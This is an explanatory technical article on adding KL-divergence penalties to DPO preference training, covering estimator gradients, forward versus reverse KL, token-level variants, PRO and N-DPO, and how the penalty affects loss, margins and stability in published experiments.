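The values of λ look tiny: 0.0001 for summarisation and 0.0002 for chat, both with β = 0.05. But log-ratios are large numbers. If two samples differ by 40 nats, the penalty's weight on them is 0.0001 × 40 / 2 = 0.002. A stored pair starts with a DPO weight of 0.025, which falls to about 0.0024 by the time its margin reaches 3. So the penalty is weak early in training and comparable to the preference term later, when drift is greater. (In the chat runs Song and colleagues also added 0.02 per token of response length to the log-ratio, so those runs don't test the KL penalty alone.)

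Like HyPO, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates reverse KL from unlabelled text generated by the policy. To control drift, it uses this estimate to adjust the size of the update instead of adding a gradient.

### Why a good estimate can have a bad gradient

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that automatically differentiating a KL estimate computed on sampled responses, without a stop-gradient, generally fails to give the correct gradient. KL depends on the policy through both the log-ratio inside the average and the responses the policy generates. Automatic differentiation accounts only for the log-ratio, because it can't pass gradients through the sampling step.

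Reinforcement learning code mostly uses three KL estimators, called k1, k2 and k3. The two-response example, with a 50/50 reference and a 90/10 policy, can be checked by hand. The true reverse KL is 0.368 nats, and its true gradient with respect to the log-odds of A, the policy's only parameter, is 0.198.

| Estimator | Value if A | Value if B | Mean value | Mean gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1: ρ | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0 |
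| k2: ρ²/2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.198 |
| k3: e^(−ρ) − 1 + ρ | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.400 |

The plain log-ratio, k1, has the right mean value, but its mean gradient is zero. Differentiating it gives $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$, which is 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B. Weighted by the probabilities of A and B, these average to 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. A penalty that differentiates k1 directly therefore only adds noise to training. This bug is easy to miss because the logged KL is correct.

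Squaring reverses the situation. The value of k2 is wrong, but its derivative is $\rho\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the same as HyPO's, so its mean gradient is right. For k3 the value is correct and never negative, which explains its popularity, but the gradient is that of forward KL. That follows from the extra term $e^{-\rho}=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, which reweights the policy's samples into samples from the reference. Tang and Munos consider the regularisation this produces incidental, and they treat the implementation as a bug. (They call KL(π_ref‖π) "reverse", the opposite of the usage here.)

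*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu et al., 2025) also argues for choosing an implementation by its gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses stop-gradients to take the logged value from the k3 estimator and the gradient from the k2 estimator.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the difference matters outside toy problems by training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Differentiating k1 directly made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unstable at three of the four penalty strengths tried. Training with k3 in the loss was stable, but subtracting k1 from the reward, which gives the same expected gradient as HyPO's step 4, worked better. At a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on science questions outside the training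 domain. These runs used tasks with checkable answers, and a weaker penalty generally worked better, so the results are weak evidence of how much a DPO run would gain.

Tang and Munos found that k3 works less well when the model is far from its reference. In reward training with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that stayed close to its reference, k3 and the correct gradient reached similar rewards at a given KL. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from it, k3 did little to reduce reverse KL, while the correct gradient reduced it steadily. DPO at low β can drift by tens of nats, so the small-drift result probably can't be relied on there.

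### Whole responses and single tokens

The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, and KL between whole responses is likewise an expected sum of next-token divergences:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Each next-token divergence is a sum over the vocabulary, so it can be computed exactly. To reduce noise, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, sample responses from the policy as usual but replace each sampled token's log-ratio with the exact next-token divergence at that position. The estimate remains unbiased, can't be negative, and never has higher variance than the plain log-ratio estimate.

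They measured the benefit on a GPT-2 model trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. With one sample per prompt, averaged over 512 prompts, both methods estimated the divergence at 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for the plain log-ratio and 0.11 for the exact version. k3, computed on whole responses, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. It was unreliable because the tuned model rarely wrote negative reviews but the original model often did, so the ratio π_ref/π could be enormous when one appeared in the sample. Preference training is meant to make some common responses rare, so whole-response k3 is a poor choice for monitoring a DPO run.

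The exact version has its own gradient error, which arises when a developer differentiates only the next-token divergences. Suppose the policy and the reference both choose X or Y as the first token with equal probability, and their continuations diverge by 2 nats after X and by zero after Y. The reverse KL is 1 nat. Differentiating only the next-token divergences pulls the continuations after X back towards the reference, but gives a zero gradient at the first position. The full gradient also makes X less likely, because X leads to divergence later. Amini and colleagues' gradient estimator includes the missing term, which is the divergence at each position multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability of the tokens before it.

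HyPO avoids this problem by multiplying the log-ratio of the whole response by the gradient of the whole response's log-probability. This adds some needless noise, since a token can't affect the log-ratios of earlier tokens. Tang and Munos remove that noise by multiplying each token's gradient by the sum of log-ratios from that token onwards. In the imitation experiment, this change and the leave-one-out baseline each reduced KL faster than the plain whole-response estimate.

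HyPO generates new responses before every update, but a developer might prefer to generate a large batch and use it for several updates. The samples then become stale, because from the second update on they come from an older policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that even k2's gradient is biased in this case, though generally less than that of k1 or k3. Amini and colleagues correct for this by weighting each log-ratio by $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$. Automatic differentiation then gives the correct gradient, because the distribution that produced the samples no longer depends on the parameters. However, the weight can become very large. If the log-probability of every token in a 500-token response rises by 0.01 nats, the weight is $e^5$, or about 148. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, study which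 weights each version of KL needs when samples are stale. For a DPO penalty, the simplest solution is to make only one update per batch of samples.

### Forward KL and the likelihood of chosen responses

Forward KL is much easier to compute:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)-\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The responses come from the frozen reference, so a developer can generate them once, before training, and differentiate the average directly. The $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ part is a constant, which leaves negative log-likelihood, the ordinary supervised loss, applied to text generated by the reference. Song and colleagues mention several 2024 methods that regularise DPO this way.

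Many DPO recipes instead add the same supervised loss to the chosen responses, which pulls the policy toward the distribution $q$ that those responses come from. Their average negative log-likelihood equals $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ plus the entropy of $q$, which doesn't depend on the policy. This loss therefore has the same expected gradient as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ for every policy exactly when $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for each prompt, and even then the two values differ by a constant.

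That condition rarely holds. If both responses in each pair are independent samples from the reference, then

$$q(y)=2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]$$

This equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ only if every response wins half of its comparisons, in which case the labels contain no information about which responses are better. If the reference is 50/50 and people prefer A to B 73% of the time, 62% of the chosen responses are A. The likelihood term then pulls the policy towards 62/38, while forward KL pulls it towards 50/50. If stronger models or people wrote the chosen responses, $q$ may be far from the reference. It can be close to the reference if the reference was itself fine-tuned on the chosen responses and learned their distribution well.

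Before the first update, the policy is a copy of the reference, so the expected gradient of forward KL is zero. The likelihood term has a nonzero gradient at that point wherever $q$ differs from the reference, so it is a second training target as well as a way to limit likelihood displacement.

Forward KL on a small stored set of samples has a related weakness, because the policy can lower the loss by memorising those texts. Comparing full next-token distributions at each position of the stored samples mostly prevents this. The gradient is then exactly zero when the policy and reference match, whichever samples are stored. The expected sum over positions is still the full forward KL because the prefixes come from the reference.

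All versions of forward KL barely penalise putting probability on responses the reference never generates. In the earlier example with three responses, where reverse KL became infinite, forward KL is only 0.1 nats higher than under the optimal policy (0.22 against 0.12). It measures how much probability A and B lost, but not where that probability went.

### Token-level KL on stored responses

A developer who wants no generation at all can compare next-token distributions along the responses already in the preference dataset. For a stored response $y$, define

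$$D(y)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this the sequential KL divergence in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*. Adding λ times the average of $D(y_w)$ and $D(y_l)$ to the DPO loss gives a penalty that is never negative and is zero only when the two models agree at every stored position. Its exact gradient can be computed by ordinary differentiation. The penalty is the KL between the models' responses only if the reference generated the stored responses. It also doesn't cover prefixes that the policy generates but that appear in no pair.

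Zeng and colleagues' own method, TDPO, uses $D$ differently. They begin with an RLHF-style objective that penalises reverse KL at every token. Solving it gives a normalising constant for each prefix, and since the two responses pass through different prefixes, these constants don't cancel as $Z(x)$ does in DPO. To remove them, Zeng and colleagues measure the value of each token relative to the reference's average at that position. The constants disappear, and the subtraction leaves a forward KL term behind. The loss of the first version, TDPO₁, is

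$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho(y_w)+D(y_w)\big]-\beta\big[\rho(y_l)+D(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

The divergences are inside the logistic function and affect the loss only through their difference. For the pair with log-ratios of +3 and −5 at β = 0.1, suppose $D(y_w)=4$ and $D(y_l)=9$. The margin of 0.80 shrinks by 0.50, and the loss rises from DPO's 0.371 to 0.554. Reducing $D(y_l)$ to 4 would bring the loss back to 0.371, but so would raising $D(y_w)$ to 9. TDPO₁ therefore encourages drift from the reference model along the chosen response.

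TDPO₂ fixes this with a stop-gradient:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)\big]-\alpha\beta\big[D(y_l)-\mathrm{sg}(D(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

The chosen response's divergence is now a fixed baseline, so training can reduce the loss through $D$ only by bringing the policy closer to the reference along the rejected response. Zeng and colleagues chose to penalise the rejected response because, in their sentiment experiment with GPT-2 Large, plain DPO drifted faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. The coefficient α controls the strength of the penalty, and they settled on 0.5 after finding that higher values made the reward hard to optimise.

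Neither version is equivalent to adding λ times KL. TDPO₂ does not directly limit drift along the chosen response. Its KL term is also inside the logistic function, so the restraint on the rejected response weakens along with the preference gradient. When the argument of σ reaches 6, both are at 0.25% of their full strength. A separate λ term stays at full strength however well the policy ranks the pair.

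### The average log-ratio on stored responses

KL is the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses. DPO code already computes $\rho(y_w)$ and $\rho(y_l)$, so their average seems the easiest penalty to add. It has the same formula as k1, but the two responses are not sampled from the policy. Over responses from any other source, the average log-ratio can be negative, which KL cannot be. For the pair above, it is (3 − 5)/2 = −1.

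Minimising the average log-ratio of the stored responses lowers the log-probabilities of both responses in each pair, and the DPO loss does not prevent this. If the responses came from the reference model, their average log-ratio estimates −KL(π_ref‖π), so minimising it maximises the forward KL. The "penalty" then rewards drift from the reference without limit and makes likelihood displacement worse.

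Some code might replace negative averages with zero. This makes the logs look sensible, but the penalty then has no effect whenever the stored responses are, on average, less likely under the policy than under the reference, which is when the policy most needs pulling back. Reversing the sign gives a likelihood term, with the qualifications already described. Squaring each log-ratio is also legitimate because it pulls the log-ratio towards zero from either side. Tang and Munos point out that the squared form suits samples from another policy, although its gradient there is no longer that of KL.

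### Costs, and a correct version

| Penalty | New text needed | Extra memory | Value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, whole responses | At every step | Reference must stay loaded | Unbiased, noisy | Unbiased, noisy |
| Reverse KL, exact next-token sums | At every step | Full distributions from both models | Unbiased, less noisy | Partial unless the code adds the prefix term |
| Forward KL on reference samples | Once, before training | None | Unbiased on fresh samples | Unbiased on fresh samples |
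| Likelihood of chosen responses | None | None | Not KL from the reference | Pulls towards the chosen responses |
| Next-token KL on stored responses | None | Full distributions from both models | Exact at stored positions only | Exact at stored positions only |

Plain DPO can score the stored pairs under the reference model once and then unload it, but HyPO has to keep it loaded because it generates new responses throughout training. Generation is a bigger burden than memory here. In the chat experiment, Song and colleagues needed 18 hours for one pass through the data, against 3 for DPO. Full next-token distributions also take up a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 1,000-token response has 128 million log-probabilities, which take up about half a gigabyte per model at four bytes each.

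This pseudocode implements the whole-response reverse KL penalty with two samples per prompt. The function `logp` sums a response's token log-probabilities, including the end-of-text token. Averaging them instead would change how strongly the penalty affects long responses.

```
for each minibatch of (x, y_w, y_l):

    # preference term, on stored responses
    gap  = logp(policy, x, y_w) - logp(ref, x, y_w)
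         - logp(policy, x, y_l) + logp(ref, x, y_l)
    pref = mean( -log_sigmoid(beta * gap) )

    # penalty, on new responses (temperature 1, no truncation)
    y1, y2 = sample(policy, x), sample(policy, x)
    a1, a2 = logp(policy, x, y1), logp(policy, x, y2)
    r1 = stop_gradient( a1 - logp(ref, x, y1) )
    r2 = stop_gradient( a2 - logp(ref, x, y2) )
    pen = mean( 0.5 * (r1 - r2) * (a1 - a2) )

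    take one step to minimise  pref + lambda * pen
    log  mean( (r1 + r2) / 2 )     # the KL estimate
```

Sampling at a lower temperature, or only from the most likely tokens, would bias the estimate, because the responses would come from a different distribution from the one that `logp` scores.

A developer can test an implementation by starting from a policy that differs from the reference and training it on the penalty alone, which should reduce the KL. When Tang and Munos ran this test on a problem with 100 possible responses, the correct gradient brought the policy back towards the reference, k3 did so more slowly, and differentiating the log-ratio directly increased the KL.

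## What does the penalty do to the training loss and the reward margin?

An explicit KL penalty makes the DPO part of the loss settle at a higher value and usually leaves a smaller reward margin. Both numbers mostly measure how far the policy has separated chosen responses from rejected ones, and the penalty is meant to limit that kind of movement, so neither change means that the model is worse.

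The direction of the effect on the loss follows from a short argument that holds for any penalty. Let $L$ be the DPO loss and $K$ the KL term. Suppose policy 1 exactly minimises $L+\lambda_1K$ and policy 2 exactly minimises $L+\lambda_2K$, with $\lambda_2$ the larger coefficient. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own coefficient:

$$L_1+\lambda_1K_1\le L_2+\lambda_1K_2,\qquad L_2+\lambda_2K_2\le L_1+\lambda_2K_1$$

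Adding the inequalities gives $(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)(K_2-K_1)\le 0$, so the larger coefficient never gives more drift. Substituting $K_2\le K_1$ into the first inequality gives $L_2\ge L_1$. Real runs stop well short of an exact minimum, so their logged values can depart from this pattern.

For a single pair, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$, so a higher loss means a smaller margin. Over a dataset, however, the mean loss and the mean margin can rise together. Two pairs with margins of 1 and 1 have a mean margin of 1 and a mean loss of 0.31, while pairs with margins of 5 and −1 have a mean margin of 2 and a mean loss of 0.66.

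### Two responses with forward KL

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and every label marks the same one as chosen. The reference gives each response a probability of 50%, and the policy gives the chosen one probability $p$. Let $h=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Because the reference gives both responses the same probability, $h$ is also the difference between their log-ratios, so the margin is $\beta h$, with β = 0.1 here. Without a penalty, the loss keeps falling as $h$ grows.

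Forward KL in this example is $\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{p}+\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{1-p}$, and its derivative with respect to $h$ is $p-\tfrac12$. The derivative of the DPO loss is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. Training stops where the two pulls balance:

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)=\lambda\,\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

The left side falls as $h$ grows and the right side rises from zero, so they cross exactly once for any positive λ. When λ is small compared with β, $p$ is almost 1 at the crossing and the equation reduces to $\sigma(-\text{margin})=\lambda/(2\beta)$, which gives a margin of $\log(2\beta/\lambda-1)$. This is log 19, about 2.94, for λ = 0.01 and log 3, about 1.10, for λ = 0.05. The approximation fails at λ = 0.1 because $p$ is well below 1. Solving the full equation gives $p$ = 0.934 and $h$ = 2.65, where both sides equal 0.0434.

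| | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap $h$, nats | 29.4 | 11.0 | 2.65 |
| Probability of the rejected response | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.000017 | 0.066 |
| Chosen reward | +0.069 | +0.069 | +0.062 |
| Rejected reward | −2.875 | −1.029 | −0.203 |
| Margin | 2.944 | 1.099 | 0.265 |
| DPO loss | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Forward KL, nats | 14.0 | 4.8 | 0.70 |
| λ × KL | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
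| Total loss | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

The DPO loss is almost six times higher at λ = 0.05 than at λ = 0.01, but the two policies behave almost identically. The policy trained at λ = 0.05 produces the rejected response about once in 59,000 attempts, and the one trained at λ = 0.01 practically never does. Most of the extra margin at λ = 0.01 comes from further lowering the probability of a response that is already rare.

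A lower training loss can come with a worse fit to people's preferences. Suppose 75% of people would prefer the chosen response, but the dataset recorded only one vote. On new labels from the same population, the expected DPO loss is 0.79 for the policy trained with λ = 0.01, 0.56 with λ = 0.05 and 0.64 with λ = 0.1, compared with 0.69 for an untrained policy. The weakest penalty gives the lowest training loss but the highest loss on new labels, because its margin of 2.94 implies that 95% of people prefer the chosen response. If everyone did prefer it, the weakest penalty would give the lowest loss on new labels too.

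### Two responses with reverse KL

Reverse KL in the same example is log 2 minus the policy's entropy. Its derivative is $h\,p(1-p)$, so the balance condition becomes

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)=\lambda\,h\,p(1-p)$$

The right side peaks at about 0.22λ near $h$ = 1.5, where $p$ is 0.82, and then shrinks roughly like $e^{-h}$. The left side shrinks only like $e^{-0.1h}$, so the preference term is always larger once the gap is wide enough. The divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats, so at λ = 0.1 the penalty adds at most 0.07 to the loss, even if the policy suppresses the rejected response completely.

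Below a λ of about 0.21, the penalty's gradient is weaker than the preference term's at every gap, so no finite optimum exists. Above that value, a policy that starts at the reference reaches a local minimum. At λ = 0.3, this minimum is at $p$ = 0.675, with a margin of 0.07 and a total loss of 0.68. Beyond it, the total loss rises slightly until $p$ is about 0.95 and then falls towards 0.21 as the gap goes to infinity, so a large enough step could carry the policy past the peak. The finite minimum becomes the global minimum only when λ reaches about 0.99.

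*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) attributes the difference to the rejected response's own term. As the policy stops producing that response, the term vanishes from reverse KL but grows without limit in a forward divergence. In the example, lowering the rejected response's probability from 0.000017 to 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ adds 9.2 nats to forward KL and 0.0002 nats to reverse KL. Reverse KL therefore does little to limit how far the policy can suppress a rejected response, although it does limit where the policy can put its probability.

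This example omits much of what happens in a language model. With only two responses, any probability the rejected one loses goes to the chosen one, so likelihood displacement can't occur. The example also has no shared parameters, so an update on one pair can't affect other text. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes another missing effect, squeezing, in which DPO moves probability from nearly all responses to the one the model already favoured most.

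The example also overstates how well forward KL protects the rejected response, because the reference produces that response half the time. A real rejected response might have a log-probability of −47 under the reference. Making it another 100 nats less likely would increase its own contribution to forward KL by less than 10⁻¹⁸ nats. In practice, forward KL limits such a drop mainly through the words and parameters the response shares with text the reference does produce. The threshold of 0.21 and the margins in the table therefore aren't targets for a real run. Song and colleagues used a λ of 0.0001 for summarisation, where divergences run to tens of nats rather than a fraction of one.

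### Reading a training log

It is useful to log the DPO loss and the KL estimate separately, along with the chosen reward, the rejected reward, the margin and the pair accuracy. The total loss is a poor way to compare runs with different values of λ, because λ is part of its definition. The weighted penalty is also a poor measure of drift. In the forward-KL table, it is largest at the middle value of λ, although drift falls steadily from left to right. When code estimates reverse KL from samples, the logged total can be negative, because the penalty term in that case is useful only for its gradient.

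The margin needs its two components beside it. All three of these pairs have a margin of 2.0 and a DPO loss of 0.127 at β = 0.1:

| | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Chosen response compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response rises | +1.5 | −0.5 | 3.3 million times more likely |
| Rejected response collapses | 0.0 | −2.0 | Unchanged |
| Both fall | −1.0 | −3.0 | 22,000 times less likely |

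Large margins tend to come from the rejected side. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so a chosen response that starts at −45 can gain at most 45 nats, while a rejected response can fall without limit. In the two-response example, the chosen reward could never exceed 0.069. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes the asymmetry in terms of gradients. As the rejected probability approaches zero, the loss's gradient with respect to it grows without limit, while the gradient with respect to the chosen probability vanishes. The gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities, however, are always equal and opposite. In a toy training run in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), plain DPO drove both probabilities to zero, and adding a supervised loss on the chosen response prevented this.

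Once the chosen and rejected rewards have both fallen, DPO does little to raise them again, because a pair's weight shrinks as its margin grows. When Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on UltraFeedback, the chosen reward rose at first and then declined continuously.

A slightly negative chosen reward isn't alarming in itself. If the chosen responses resemble the reference model's own output, an average chosen reward of −0.3 at β = 0.1 corresponds to about 3 nats of forward KL. A much lower average is a reason to read samples of the model's output.

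*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines pair accuracy as the share of pairs with a positive margin. Accuracy is 0% at the first step, because every margin is zero and a zero margin does not count as positive. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that a positive margin means only that the ratio of chosen to rejected probability has increased relative to the reference. Suppose the reference gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −40, and training moves them to −46 and −41. The margin is positive, so the pair counts as correct, but the rejected response is still about 148 times as likely as the chosen one under the policy.

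Some pairs can never count as correct because their chosen and rejected responses are identical. Yang and colleagues reproduce an example from UltraFeedback in which both are "Female." The two responses always have the same log-ratio, so the margin stays at zero and the loss at 0.693.

Accuracy and margin are more informative about λ together than alone. In the two-response example, the margin falls by a factor of 11 across the forward-KL table, while accuracy is 100% at every λ. If a stronger penalty shrinks the margin on held-out pairs but leaves their accuracy unchanged, the policy has become less extreme without losing the ranking. If accuracy also falls towards 50%, the penalty is probably preventing the policy from learning the preferences.

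### Experiments that restrain absolute likelihoods

No published experiment appears to vary the weight of an explicit KL penalty on DPO and report both the DPO loss and the reward margin. Song and colleagues, for instance, report win rates, reward-model scores and reverse KL for summarisation. The closest evidence comes from methods that use other means to discourage the likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses from falling together.

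The simplest of these multiplies the rejected reward by a factor $f$ slightly below 1 inside the DPO loss. The loss then changes when both log-ratios fall by the same amount. For the pair with log-ratios of +3 (chosen) and −5 (rejected), the loss is 0.403 at β = 0.1 and $f$ = 0.8. It rises to 0.474 if both log-ratios fall by 10, whereas plain DPO gives 0.371 in both cases.

Yang and colleagues prove that, to first order, one step of this method differs from one DPO step in its effect on the chosen likelihood and on a smoothed version of pair accuracy by amounts proportional to $1-f$. Whether each effect is larger or smaller than under DPO depends on the overlap between the two responses' gradients. In the earlier example of two overlapping gradients, setting $f$ = 0.8 changes the chosen response's rate of change from −0.2 to +0.04 and the rejected one's from −1.05 to −0.6, in units of the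 pair's weight. The chosen response becomes more likely instead of less likely, but the gap between the two responses grows at 0.64 instead of 0.85.

They also measured the signs on UltraFeedback's test set, using a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Relative to DPO, the change would raise the likelihood of the chosen response for 71.4% of pairs and slow the growth of the margin for 81.7%. These calculations are for the start of training, so they don't show the result of a full run.

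Guo and colleagues derive Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) from an idealised DPO loss that averages over every possible pair of responses. The gradient of this loss has two parts. One raises or lowers each response's reward according to how often the response wins its comparisons. The other is a regulariser that uses no preference labels and pulls the difference between any two rewards towards zero. Ordinary DPO applies this regulariser only to the labelled pair, so changing both rewards by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. Applying it to all responses would also determine their absolute probabilities, but there are too many responses to enumerate.

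PRO therefore treats all unlabelled responses as a single "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus that of the labelled ones. Since any particular long response is extremely unlikely, the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly 1 under both models. Its implicit reward is then almost zero, and in their experiments the researchers set it to zero. For pairs, the loss becomes, up to a constant factor,

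$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)+g(r_w)+g(r_l),\qquad g(r)=-\tfrac12\log\sigma(r)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards. Each extra term acts like a comparison between a labelled response and everything else in which the vote is tied. The derivative of $g$ is $\sigma(r)-\tfrac12$, so it pulls a reward back towards zero from either side.

For a single pair with unrestricted rewards, the minimum lies at a chosen reward of +0.76 and a rejected reward of −0.76. The margin is 1.51 and the DPO part of the loss is 0.20. Lowering both rewards by 1 would leave the DPO part unchanged but raise the total by 0.21. (The total starts at 2.08, three times 0.693, so a developer shouldn't compare it with a plain DPO log.)

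In the UltraFeedback run described above, PRO kept the chosen reward positive throughout training. Guo and colleagues made one pass through the data, taking the highest-scored of four responses to each prompt as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. They then compared each method's best result over the same range of β. Selecting β after seeing the results inflates both methods' scores. PRO scored 6.06 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, against 5.52 for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with GPT-4's, PRO won 20.2% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 18.4% for DPO. Without the correction, PRO won 19.6% and DPO 19.8%.

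Another of their experiments suggests that a separate coefficient can do something that β can't. It used a version of PRO that learns from single responses labelled good or bad, with a coefficient α on the regulariser. The researchers discarded 99% of the good responses in Anthropic's dialogue dataset and trained a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. With α at 2.5, the model wrote meaningless repetitions and won only 5.6% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses. Raising β tenfold and then a hundredfold didn't solve the problem, but raising α to 17.5 brought the win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% from the full dataset. They attribute this to the regulariser's pull levelling off at large reward differences, with β controlling how soon it levels off and α controlling how high the level is.

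PRO can't tell unlabelled responses apart, so unlike reverse KL it doesn't control which of them gains probability.

**Normalized Rewards.** The closest thing to a λ ablation comes from Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. Their method, N-DPO, averages log-probabilities over tokens and adds a penalty on changes in the pair's combined probability:

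$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar\pi(y)$ is the response's probability raised to the power of one over its length. If both responses in the pair whose log-probabilities moved from −45 and −47 to −42 and −52 have 50 tokens, the squared term is 0.0002. If both log-probabilities then fall by another 10 nats, it rises to 0.046, about 200 times higher. The penalty is therefore small when probability moves from the rejected response to the chosen one, and much larger when both probabilities fall. It isn't a KL divergence, and it covers only the responses in the data.

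Im and colleagues trained three models for one pass through UltraFeedback and reported margins and pair accuracy at three values of λ:

| Model | Margin at λ = 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Accuracy at λ = 0.025 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2.36 | 2.24 | 2.09 | 84.6% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.30 | 3.22 | 3.05 | 79.1% | 78.9% |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 2.59 | 2.44 | 2.30 | 76.0% | 76.2% |

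Quadrupling λ cut the margin by 8% to 11% and changed accuracy by little more than a percentage point at most. This matches the expected pattern of a smaller margin with nearly the same ranking. But the comparison isn't clean, because the researchers tuned β and the learning rate separately at each λ and didn't report the DPO loss alongside the margins. The margins are also in different units from those of ordinary DPO. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) caution in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that coefficients for per-token and whole-response rewards have different scales, and that tuning them separately doesn't make their KL regularisation equal. Im and colleagues' final β values were 0.01 to 0.03 for DPO and 1 to 3 for N-DPO.

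On Llama, N-DPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 21.7% to 25.0%, a relative gain of 15%, although the abstract reports more than 20%. Part of the gain may come from averaging over tokens rather than from the penalty. In a separate comparison, adding the penalty to a version that already used averaging raised the win rate by 0.9 percentage points for Llama, 1.9 for Mistral and 0.7 for OLMo.

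In their token-level analysis of Llama responses after DPO, most log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically near −10. At β = 0.1, one such token lowers a response's reward by 1.0, so the chosen reward can fall below zero without the whole response becoming unlikely. N-DPO made these extreme drops much smaller on Llama and kept the chosen likelihood roughly steady.

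The results were less clear for the other two models. On Mistral, the average token log-ratio was lower with N-DPO than with DPO (−0.48 against −0.30), and the most extreme token fell further. OLMo's average was also lower with N-DPO (−0.38 against −0.16), but its most extreme token fell less. The N-DPO runs used learning rates about three times higher than the DPO runs, which could explain the larger shifts.

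## Does the penalty make training more stable, and what does it cost?

An explicit KL penalty can both keep a DPO-trained model closer to its reference and improve its output, but the direct evidence comes from small models and short texts. In those experiments, the penalty did not make results more consistent across runs, and training took several times as long.

A smoothly falling DPO loss is poor evidence of stability, because the model's output can get worse at the same time. Better measures are the KL divergence from the reference model on freshly generated responses, the spread of results across random seeds, the model's behaviour over extra passes through the data, and the amount of degenerate text, such as endless repetition. A penalty can improve one of these and leave the others unchanged.

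### Reverse KL added to DPO

Song and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using either DPO or HyPO. HyPO is DPO with an added reverse-KL penalty on the policy's own samples. Both methods started from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, made one pass through about 93,000 preference pairs, and used β = 0.05. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. The table gives means over three seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

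| | DPO, 1.4B | HyPO, 1.4B | DPO, 2.8B | HyPO, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 42.17% (2.5) | 46.44% (2.39) | 44.39% (0.4) | 50.50% (1.89) |
| Reward-model score | 0.16 (0.05) | 0.37 (0.05) | 2.43 (0.10) | 2.51 (0.13) |
| Reverse KL, nats | 44.90 (1.29) | 27.07 (2.34) | 68.95 (3.08) | 48.98 (4.23) |

The clearest result is that KL fell by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one, far more than the variation between seeds. The improvement in win rate is convincing for the larger model, but for the smaller one it is less than twice the standard deviation across seeds. The larger model's reward-model scores barely differ.

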